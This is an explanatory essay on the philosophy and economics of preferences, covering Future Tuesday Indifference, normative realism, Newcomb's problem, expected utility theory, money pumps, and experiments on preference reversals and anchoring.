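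In her 2009 essay on the case, Street asks us to imagine the man in detail. Richard Chappell reports and disputes her reply in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one reading, close to Parfit's own description, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content to have booked the operation, but by Tuesday morning he is desperate to cancel it. His Monday self would have a motive to lock a door that his Tuesday self would have a motive to break down. It is almost as though someone else took over his body once a week. This conflict could explain why he seems badly off, without any appeal to facts about what he ought to want.

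On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He notices the pain but stays calm, so he may not suffer from it in the ordinary way. If so, booking the operation for a Tuesday is sensible.

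Chappell objects that Indy isn't really responding to the day of the week. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To separate the day from this detachment, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. On Tuesday, it would make him suffer intensely while convincing him that it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself. On Wednesday, it would make him suffer moderately. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses the worse suffering on Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

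This shows that Indy is a poor substitute for the man Parfit needs. The purer version cares about the name of the day, so a ship's captain could make an hour of agony matter to him, or stop mattering, by steering across the International Date Line. His preference is certainly arbitrary. Chappell also calls it irrational, but he says himself that this verdict rests on intuition, and Street can explain the intuition differently. We want to avoid suffering on every day of the week, so we are bound to be appalled by someone who doesn't. The case makes Street's view uncomfortable, but I don't expect it to persuade someone who already thinks that reasons depend on values.

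The discomfort is worse when the example is cruelty. Julia Driver, in her chapter of the book Kirchin edited, considers a perfectly coherent Caligula who values harming others. Unlike Street, Parfit can say that Caligula has no reason to harm anyone. Driver prefers a view based on David Hume's, on which a desire gives a reason only if people could endorse it from a general point of view that leaves out their individual quirks. Caligula's desire fails that test. But the test depends on the shared concerns of social creatures, and Driver admits that we can't use it to learn anything about the reasons of an intelligent creature that isn't social.

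Driver also doubts that Parfit's view explains much. He holds that pain would be bad in any possible world, but a claim can be necessarily true without anyone having an explanation of it. Her example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked billions of cases. If the conjecture is true, it couldn't have been false, but there may be no unified reason why it is true. Similarly, even if pain is bad in every possible world, we could still ask why it is bad.

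### If facts about reasons are strange, what about beliefs?

Terence Cuneo, an American philosopher, defends moral realism with an argument that others call "companions in guilt". It compares moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what people ought to believe:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

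The first premise rests on how similar facts about what one ought to believe seem to be to facts about what one ought to do. Nobody has observed either kind. Both are supposed to apply to people whether they like it or not, and evolution shaped our intuitions about both. *Realism and Rationality* notes that nearly all the standard objections to moral realism apply just as well to normative realism in general. One can therefore make the same argument for facts about what it is rational to want.

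The second premise is hard to reject because we rely on it whenever we argue. If it is false, nobody ought to believe that it is false. Parfit said that we could not have decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths, since the fact that we had those reasons would itself be a normative truth. He granted that a sceptical argument might succeed even if it undermined itself.

Streumer rejects the second premise anyway. He accepts that there is no reason to believe his theory, and he thinks people can't fully believe it, because they would have to think there was a reason to believe it. But a theory could be true even if nobody had any reason to believe it, so neither claim refutes his theory. Olson makes a related point by distinguishing reasons from arguments. An error theorist can offer a valid argument with true premises without claiming that anyone ought to accept the conclusion.

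Christopher Cowie attacks the first premise instead. He argues that claims about evidence may only describe how strongly one thing supports another, which need not involve anything strange. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the pavement is wet nine times in ten when it rains and one time in ten when it doesn't. Given a wet pavement, the probability of rain is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

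Anyone can work this out, including someone who doesn't think people ought to believe anything. But the calculation needs the initial 30 per cent, and what initial probability a person ought to have is again a normative question.

Another way to make epistemic norms less mysterious is to say that people follow them because they are useful. Michael Hannon and Elise Woodard describe a difficulty with this view in the abstract of a manuscript listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of In defense of future Tuesday indifference*. If usefulness explains why these norms have authority over us, it is puzzling that breaking them seems improper even when we would benefit. A patient might recover faster if she overestimated her chances, but most of us would still think she had misjudged the evidence. Hannon and Woodard suggest that the explanation has to be more social.

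The comparison is less helpful for preferences than for morality in general. A belief that it rained is false if it didn't rain, so beliefs have a standard of success that doesn't depend on any special facts about reasons. It is much less clear what standard the Tuesday man's preference fails to meet. A realist can say that it fails to match what is worth wanting, but the argument was supposed to establish that some things are worth wanting in this sense.

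### What do decision theorists disagree about?

Garfinkel wrote *Realism and Rationality*, posted in September 2019, because he was puzzled by the rationalist community, a loose group of people interested in improving their reasoning. Many of its members called themselves anti-realists, yet they argued about which decision theory was correct and talked as though people really ought to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. He compared this to an atheist enthusiastically following debates about which god is the true one.

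Decision theorists often argue about Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time shows you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news, which is taking only the second box. That is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theorists recommend the act with the best effects, which is taking both boxes. Your choice can't change what is already in them, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever she predicted.

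As Garfinkel's essay points out, the two sides agree about how much money each kind of person tends to win. They also agree about what the choice causes and what it is evidence for. They seem to disagree only about what you should do. If there is no fact about that, neither theory is correct.

Defining terms does not seem to resolve the disagreement. Garfinkel borrows an argument for this from Parfit, with the example of a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain. The man can accept a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a lollipop and a trillion years of equally intense pleasure. The expected pleasure cancels out the torture, so the expected value of accepting is a trillionth of a lollipop. A theorist who maximises expected value says he should accept, and one who dislikes risk says he should refuse. If "should" meant "maximises expected value", the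 first theorist would be stating a triviality and the second would be making an elementary mistake, but neither seems to be doing that.

One of Garfinkel's readers replied that such language is shorthand. A physicist who knows that simultaneity is relative can still tell a friend that two things happened at the same time, because both understand that she means roughly the same time for someone on Earth. Similarly, "you should use Bayes' rule" might mean that the rule produces the most accurate beliefs, and that the speaker thinks accurate beliefs would be good for you. This reading works well for Bayes' rule but less well for the lollipop, because the two theorists would have nothing left to disagree about once they had spelled out their shorthand.

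I think the expressivists have a better answer. Two people in a car can agree about every road on the map and still disagree about where to go. Likewise, the decision theorists might be disagreeing about what to do when they meet the predictor. Realism would not end the discussion either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, stresses that conclusions about what is rational, unlike scientific ones, ideally lead to action. Taking one box is the best news, and taking both has the best effects. Discovering which of these properties the English word "rational" refers to would hardly settle which boxes to take.

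Anti-realists can also study how different procedures perform. Garfinkel accepts that this question has a factual answer once somebody specifies the measure of performance precisely enough, but the answer depends heavily on the measure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal therefore does better if we imagine changing only one agent's procedure, while cooperation does better if we imagine changing both agents' procedures together.

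Garfinkel doesn't quite call himself a realist, and he finds the idea of a property of "should-ness" suspicious. His criticism is most effective against people who infer "so just do what you want" from "there are no facts about what you should do". That conclusion is itself a claim about what to do, and the premise supports it no more than it supports any other instruction.

### From norms to preferences

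These arguments matter for preferences because people use norms of rationality to work out what others want. Suppose a hospital's booking clerk sees that a patient has chosen an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday. She will probably conclude that he wants to avoid pain, as everyone does, and misread the form, rather than that he doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays. She is applying a version of what philosophers call the principle of charity, by attributing the more sensible desire to him and treating his choice as a mistake.

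If there are no facts about which desires are sensible, it is unclear what makes her interpretation right, because the patient's ticks on the form fit both accounts. Some people see Armstrong's claim that we can't tell goals from mistakes by observing behaviour as a case of the old problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". An attribution that depends on a norm seems no more factual than the norm.

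The connection may look even closer on judgementalism, the view that preferences are all-things-considered judgements about which option is more desirable. Thoma (2019) discusses this view in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*. If these judgements are about what is really worth wanting, an error theorist would have to say that they are all false. But even if the office worker is wrong that fruit is more desirable, because nothing is, it could still be a fact that she thinks so.

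The clerk can also defend her interpretation without relying on any norm. If 990 of every 1,000 patients who tick the worse operation have misread the form, and the other ten really don't mind, she should expect this patient to change his answer when she phones him. She assumes that people mostly avoid pain, which is a claim about people that could be false. Similarly, a detective can predict a burglar's route by assuming that he will avoid the cameras, without thinking that burglars ought to succeed.

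This defence works only if decision theory can be used to predict people's choices without being used to judge them. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes three roles for the theory: guiding choices, assessing them, and explaining or predicting them. Bermúdez argues that a theory must play all three roles to play any of them, and that no version of decision theory can play all three, so none can play any. The reviewer is less convinced. The burglar example suggests that decision theory can often predict choices, at least, without also guiding or assessing them.

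Prediction will not settle every case, though. Suppose that "she wants the fruit but is weak-willed" and "she wants the chocolate but likes to look sensible" predict the office worker's behavior equally well. A normative realist might try to break the tie by choosing the interpretation on which she wants what she has most reason to want. Anti-realists about norms can't do that, and the method is doubtful even for realists, because people often fail to want what they ought to want.

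## What a utility function says about the person it describes

If a person's choices were enough to work out what she wants, nobody would need norms to choose between interpretations. Economists have a standard method that seems to work out what people want from their choices alone. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. An economist can then ask the office worker about a few gambles and calculate a utility for fruit, though it is less clear whether that number describes anything in her.

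### Four conditions on gambles

A gamble gives each of several outcomes a probability. The notation pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. L and N can be gambles themselves, and only the final chances matter. L ~ M means that she is indifferent between L and M. Demski lists the four conditions under their usual names. Completeness and transitivity are the familiar conditions on a preference ordering, applied here to gambles. Continuity and independence are new:

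- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: for any gamble N and any p above zero, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Suppose the office worker ranks chocolate above fruit, and fruit above being hit by a bus. Continuity requires some gamble between chocolate and being hit by the bus to be exactly as good for her as fruit. This is less reckless than it sounds, since she accepts a tiny chance of being hit whenever she crosses the road to buy chocolate. Independence requires that if she likes chocolate at least as much as fruit, she also likes a coin toss for chocolate or nothing at least as much as a coin toss for fruit or nothing. Experiments have shown that people often break this condition.

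If she meets all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The converse also holds, so anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility meets the conditions. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, proves both directions, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a proof that a computer can check.

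Peterson begins by picking out a best and a worst prize. At the trolley, the office worker's best prize is chocolate (A) and her worst is nothing (C), with fruit (B) in between. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. By continuity, some gamble between chocolate and nothing is exactly as good to her as fruit for certain. If it is the gamble with a 60 per cent chance of chocolate, then

u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

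Now we offer her a coin toss between chocolate and fruit. By independence, we can replace the fruit with the 60 per cent gamble without making the toss better or worse for her. Her total chance of chocolate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is also the toss's expected utility. Every gamble over the three snacks reduces in the same way to a chance of chocolate, and she prefers the higher chance. So on this scale, a gamble's expected utility is the chance of chocolate that she finds equally good.

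### What the 0.6 measures

We chose 1 and 0 arbitrarily as the two ends of the scale. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 20, chocolate gets 70, fruit 50 and nothing 20. The gamble is still as good as fruit, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. Any function v = au + b, with a above zero, represents her preferences as well as u does, and no other function has expected values that always rank her options in the order she prefers them.

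The same thing happens when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. "Chocolate is worth 1.67 times as much to her as fruit" is true of the original numbers and false of the new ones, so it isn't a fact about her. But on both scales, the step from nothing to fruit is 1.5 times as large as the step from fruit to chocolate (0.6 against 0.4, and 30 against 20). When we knew only how she ranked the snacks, this comparison was arbitrary too.

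Different sets of utility numbers can represent the same preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use this as an example of a theory that goes beyond its evidence. They think it is harmless unless someone treats the numbers as amounts of satisfaction and compares them between people. If one person's utilities for three snacks are 70, 50 and 20 and a colleague's are 7, 5 and 2, we can't conclude that the colleague enjoys the snacks a tenth as much.

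Even the figure of one and a half may not measure how much she enjoys anything. Suppose one woman likes fruit nearly as much as chocolate and doesn't mind risk, while another finds fruit rather dull but hates the risk of getting nothing. Both might be indifferent at 60 per cent. Daniel Bernoulli used the same formula in the eighteenth century, but according to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted it somewhat differently. They started from preferences between gambles, so the utilities they derived reflect everything that shaped those preferences, including any dislike of risk.

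### The cube of expected utility

Suppose we cube the expected utility of each gamble. Fruit for certain now gets 0.6³ = 0.216, and so does the 60 per cent gamble. The coin toss between chocolate and fruit gets 0.8³ = 0.512. Cubing never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the new numbers rank every gamble as before.

But they aren't expectations. Chocolate still gets 1 and nothing still gets 0, so a 60 per cent chance of chocolate would have to get 0.6 if its number were the average of its prizes' numbers, and it gets 0.216. (It matters that we cube at the end. If we cubed the utility of each snack and then took the average, fruit would get 0.216 and the gamble 0.6, and she would no longer be indifferent.)

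So the utility function is unique only among functions that work by averaging. Her ranking of gambles fits a mind that places fruit 60 per cent of the way from nothing to chocolate. It fits equally well a mind that places fruit 21.6 per cent of the way up and combines the values by a rule other than averaging, or one that has no such quantities and relies on habit or a feel for the odds. We therefore can't conclude from her ranking alone that she computes expectations.

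Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, illustrate the general point with a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act, don't change. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, yet he acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because preferences are its only input.

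The objection that no mind could work like that is a claim about psychology that needs its own support, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every version of it runs into trouble. If the claim is that real people's desires match the utilities in the theorem, a large body of evidence suggests that people don't maximise expected utility. If the claim is only that their desires would match if they met the theorem's conditions, nobody has evidence about such people. We could instead define a person's utilities as the numbers the theorem produces. Then anyone who breaks the conditions has no utilities, and anyone who meets them maximises expected utility by definition, so telling her that she ought to is pointless.

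We can always rescue the theory by attributing more desires to people. Many people will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say that they take a special pleasure in grocery bargains. But Meacham and Weisberg object that if we let utility include every impulse, habit and bias, it is just whatever is left of preference once we have factored out belief.

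### Is only the ranking real?

A similar problem arises for beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees with Meacham and Weisberg that such theorems don't show that the derived probabilities are the person's degrees of belief. For example, the formula 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 into 0, 2 and 8, which aren't probabilities but keep the same order. A person with these degrees of belief could have the same preferences as someone whose degrees of belief were the original probabilities, provided she combined beliefs and desires by a different rule.

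The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed in 2000 that these are different descriptions of one state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. On his view, it can be a fact that the office worker thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it much more likely. If we treat utilities the same way, she really ranks the snacks and the gambles, but there is no fact about whether fruit lies 60 or 21.6 per cent of the way up the scale.

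Meacham and Weisberg reply that this discards too much. People hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would have to think harder if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain the difference. They also reject the compromise of using the numbers as a convenient fiction while believing only in the ranking, because, they say, our reasons for believing in the ranking are equally reasons for believing in the relative sizes of the gaps.

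Their reply shows that magnitudes can explain some things, but it relies on evidence about hesitation, which isn't part of a preference ordering. The same kind of evidence could help us choose between the original utilities and their cubes. If fruit has a utility of 0.6, it is closer to chocolate than to nothing, so we might expect the office worker to hesitate longer between fruit and chocolate than between fruit and nothing. If fruit has a utility of 0.216, we might expect the reverse. A realist about the strength of her preferences can therefore hope to measure it, but will need evidence beyond the theorem.

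### Three cars and a dealer

Philosophers often defend transitivity by describing what could happen to someone who lacks it. Guala gives an example of how a sensible person might come to lack it. A buyer is comparing three cars:

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

A buyer choosing among cars X, Y and Z finds it hard to weigh comfort, speed and price against each other, so she compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on more features. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

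Suppose she owns Y, and would pay at least £100 to swap any car for one she prefers. A dealer can then run a money pump on her:

1. He offers her X in return for Y and £100. She prefers X to Y, so she accepts.
2. He offers her Z in return for X and £100. She prefers Z to X, so she accepts.
3. He offers her Y in return for Z and £100. She prefers Y to Z, so she accepts.

She now has the car she started with and is £300 poorer. Ten rounds would cost her £3,000.

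The standard objection is that she can foresee this. Suppose she knows which three offers the dealer will make, and that he will leave as soon as she turns one down. She can work out that if she held Z, she would pay to get Y back. Giving up X for Z would therefore leave her with Y and £300 poorer, while refusing would leave her with X and only £100 poorer, which she prefers. So she pays £100 to swap Y for X, the car she likes better, and then stops.

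Philosophers have responded with schemes that exploit foresight. Suppose she owns X, and the dealer offers to go away for £100. If she refuses, he will offer to swap X for Y at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap X for Z. She knows she would accept Z, because she prefers it to X. Turning down Y therefore means ending up with Z, and she prefers Y to Z, so she would take Y. Refusing to pay means ending up with Y, and she would rather keep X and be £100 poorer. So she pays £100 to keep a car she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

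She can still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it, even when she would rather have Z. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can stick to such a plan. Either way, the argument supports only the conditional norm that people who dislike losing money for nothing, and who may meet dealers like this one, have a reason to avoid cyclic preferences or to avoid acting on them one trade at a time. It gives much less reason to predict that people's preferences are transitive. The dealer has to know the buyer's preferences, and the buyer has to keep trading after she notices the loss. Most people would presumably refuse a second round, so the rarity of people ruined this way is weak evidence about how common cycles are.

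The argument also doesn't determine which car she wants. She can break the cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences. If she gives up preferring Z to X, her ranking becomes X, Y, Z. Giving up X over Y makes it Y, Z, X, and giving up Y over Z makes it Z, X, Y, so each car comes first in one of the rankings. A realist can reply that she cares about comfort, speed and price to definite degrees, and that weighing them would settle which car she wants. That may be true, but it is a further claim about her that doesn't follow from consistency alone.

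### What economists mean by "preference"

Philosophers of economics disagree about what a preference ordering is an ordering of. On Samuelson's behavioural reading, it describes choices. In 1938 he showed that the standard theory of consumer demand needs only one restriction on them, which is that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the other over the first. Suppose apples cost £1 and chocolate bars £2, and a shopper with £10 buys six apples and two bars. Two apples and three bars would have cost her only £8, so she has selected the first basket over the second. She breaks the restriction if she later buys the second basket on a day when she could have afforded the first. An economist can check this from her receipts without any theory of her mind, which is the great attraction of the approach. (Some historians doubt that Samuelson was a committed behaviourist.)

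When people lack information, their choices may not reveal their preferences. In an example of Guala's, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent makes the same choice with the opposite preference: he goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what Tony and Vincent believe, but we can infer their beliefs from their behaviour only if we already know their preferences.

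Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference theory, accepts part of this objection. She allows that economists need to know something about a person's beliefs to say which options he is choosing between, but she still treats the preference as a pattern in his choices. On this view, Tony is choosing between a meal at Bella Napoli and a walk to a restaurant he thinks is shut. His choice then reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants when both are open, which is the right result. The approach does less well with Holmes after the blow to his head. Everything he wants has changed, but because he chooses as before, the approach implies that his preferences are the same. Guala (2012), in *Are preferences for real?*, identifies a more general problem. He suggests that behaviourism may be the only defensible reading of choice theory for people who want to avoid unobservable entities,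 but they then have to deny that preferences cause actions. If the office worker's preference for the chocolate is just her tendency to take it, that preference can't be what caused her to take it.

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued for a radical version of this approach, "mindless economics", in which choices are the only admissible evidence and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List object that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence available to a science also tends to grow, as it did in physics with the Higgs boson, so economists have no good reason to rule out what people say about themselves or measurements of their bodies as evidence.

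Dietrich and List are mentalists, who hold that preferences are real mental states. They think we should accept the existence of whatever our best theories are committed to, as we do with electrons, and they define a theory's commitments as whatever appears in every acceptable model of it. By that standard, expected utility theory commits us to the office worker's ranking and to the relative sizes of the steps between snacks, but not to a zero point. This argument is strong as long as one theory is clearly the best, but weaker when rivals tie. They say that if we insisted there was no fact to decide between theories with the same observable implications, we would have to accept that the matter is indeterminate. If no possible evidence could decide between the colleague who says "fruit but weak-willed" and the one who says "chocolate but posing", their argument gives us no reason to prefer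 either.

Hausman's view is closer to everyday speech. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. This explains how Tony can prefer Vesuvio while walking to Bella Napoli, and how people can have preferences about hurricanes. According to Dietrich and List, Hausman counts preferences as part of common-sense reality, along with tables and chairs. He denies that they are hidden entities like electrons.

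Habits are harder for Hausman to explain. Guala describes Tony refusing pepperoni pizza three times after it once made him ill. One time his stomach turned, another time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and the last time he refused without thinking. Guala thinks it is correct to attribute the same preference to Tony each time, although Tony may not have compared any options the last time. Hausman could say that Tony had stored an earlier evaluation, but he would need a way to distinguish a stored evaluation from a mere habit.

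The example suits Guala's view that preferences are dispositions that can have many different causes. Unlike the mentalists, he thinks some of these causes aren't psychological. Suppose a hiring committee has three members. One ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown, another Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third Jones, Brown, Smith. In a series of two-way votes, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, all by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are cyclic, like the car buyer's, but not because it is trying to save mental effort. Changing the voting rule might remove the cycle, but changing how the committee describes the candidates won't.

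Guala also attributes preferences to animals, because their behaviour changes systematically with costs and benefits. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. But a heating system that switches to gas when electricity becomes too expensive also responds systematically to costs. If that is enough for a preference, it is hard to see why satisfying preferences should matter morally. Otherwise, Guala needs a further condition, and a mentalist will suggest that only things with minds have preferences.

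Samir Okasha thinks the right interpretation depends on what we use decision theory for. As Dietrich and List summarise his position, there are good reasons for a mentalist reading when we want to explain choices, but a behavioural reading is appropriate when we want to prescribe them. This fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that someone whose choices satisfy the four conditions chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, whatever is going on in her mind. We can therefore recommend the conditions to her without claiming to know how strong her desires are, and it doesn't matter that the cube of expected utility would describe her equally well.

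Such a recommendation leaves out whether people do what they want. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the glass of single malt whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If he always chooses as a consistent puritan would, he has broken none of the four conditions. Most of us would still say that he failed to do what he wanted, and we can say that only if what he wanted is something more than what he chose.

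## What experiments on choice have found

To say that Jones failed to do what he wanted when he poured away the whisky, we need evidence of what he wanted besides the pouring. We could ask him how much he would sell the glass for, or have him choose between whisky and water a week in advance. If he has a settled ranking of his options, these methods should all reveal it. Psychologists and economists have compared such methods in experiments since the late 1960s, and the results often conflict.

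### Two bets worth the same on average

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- The safe bet has a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen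 the safe bet.

Indifference doesn't explain this. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average rating was 2.9, and it was just as high when their prices later contradicted their choices.

Random slips don't explain it either. Suppose a student has one true favourite in each pair but sometimes makes a mistake when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that the safe bet is the true favourite. From the frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price, Lichtenstein and Slovic could calculate p(1 − p). This product can't exceed 0.25, but the first experiment gave 0.295. Even if p were 0.5, which gives the maximum of 0.25, slips would produce both kinds of contradiction equally often. The students picked the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in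 only 3.1 per cent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. In their view, someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the relative size of the losses affected only their choices. The students in this experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, which discouraged extreme overpricing of the long shots. Reversals became less common, though 46 of 66 students still made the expected kind at a higher rate than the other.

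A third experiment used real money and a roulette wheel. Fourteen men made every choice three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. Six men still reversed whenever they had picked the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

The experimenter then tried to talk eleven of them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three gave in only after he described a money pump. A student whose prices for the two bets above were as far from the average payouts as those in the first experiment would buy the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell that for $3.88, leaving him with neither bet and $3.62 poorer. The other two refused to change anything. One participant said that he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, and that they were sound enough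 for betting. The nine who gave way may have realised what they really preferred, or they may have tired of arguing with an experimenter who pushed harder the longer they held out.

### Did the students have a ranking to report?

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that attempts to infer people's utilities from their choices or the prices they give deserve suspicion. Slovic and other researchers later described preferences as often constructed, meaning that people form them while answering the question. On this view, a student has attitudes to odds and prizes but no ranking of the two bets before he is asked. Which question he is asked then influences how he combines those attitudes.

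A realist could reply that the choices reveal the true ranking and the prices distort it. One participant defended a price by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter mentioned that he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning, he admitted he hadn't been thinking of the odds. His price sounds more like a slip than evidence of a second set of desires. But the choices weren't total evaluations in Hausman's sense either. The relative size of the prizes had almost no influence on them (the correlation was −0.03), though people who bet for money presumably care how much they can win.

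In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to get rid of the effect by varying the method, in case a flaw in the psychologists' design had produced it. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among the customers of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average, so inexperience with gambling is a poor explanation.

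The real-money reversals could still be consistent with a stable ranking. To give the fourteen men a reason to state honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as a man's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played it. A man who would accept $5 gains nothing by asking for $6, because he would only miss the offers in between. But this procedure makes every price part of a larger gamble, and the reasoning assumes that he obeys the independence condition. Someone with a stable ranking that breaks independence might do better by stating a price other than the lowest he would accept. This can't explain the reversals in the first experiment, though, because the students only imagined selling their tickets and no offers followed.

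### A price from a social security number

In a class of 55 business students, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), presented six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. Then she stated the most she would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. These are the average prices for three of the five groups into which the economists sorted the students by number:

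| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers offered more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Yet over 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

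A price is also a ranking, because it places a product above some sums of money and below others. A typical student in the lowest group would rather have $30 than the keyboard, and a typical student in the highest group would rather have the keyboard. Social security numbers have nothing to do with taste in keyboards, so presumably many students in each group would have ranked the two the other way if they had started from a different number. If so, those students lacked a settled ranking as well as a sense of the scale.

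Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student's range for the average wine runs from $5 to $30, and she is asked whether she would buy it at an arbitrary price of $25. Her range doesn't settle the question, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. She remembers that answer and makes later ones fit it. For example, having accepted $25 for the average wine, she reasons that the rare one must be worth more. Her answers may then look just like those of someone who had a settled price all along.

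The other experiments mostly used unpleasant noises, so that people could try the experience before pricing it. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second scream through headphones. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, the 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents to hear more of the sound, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the gap between them didn't close with practice.

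In another experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their Social Security numbers into a sum of money. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to hear the noise again, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers. The students then ranked how annoying the noise was relative to events such as missing a bus and having a blood test, and their numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking.

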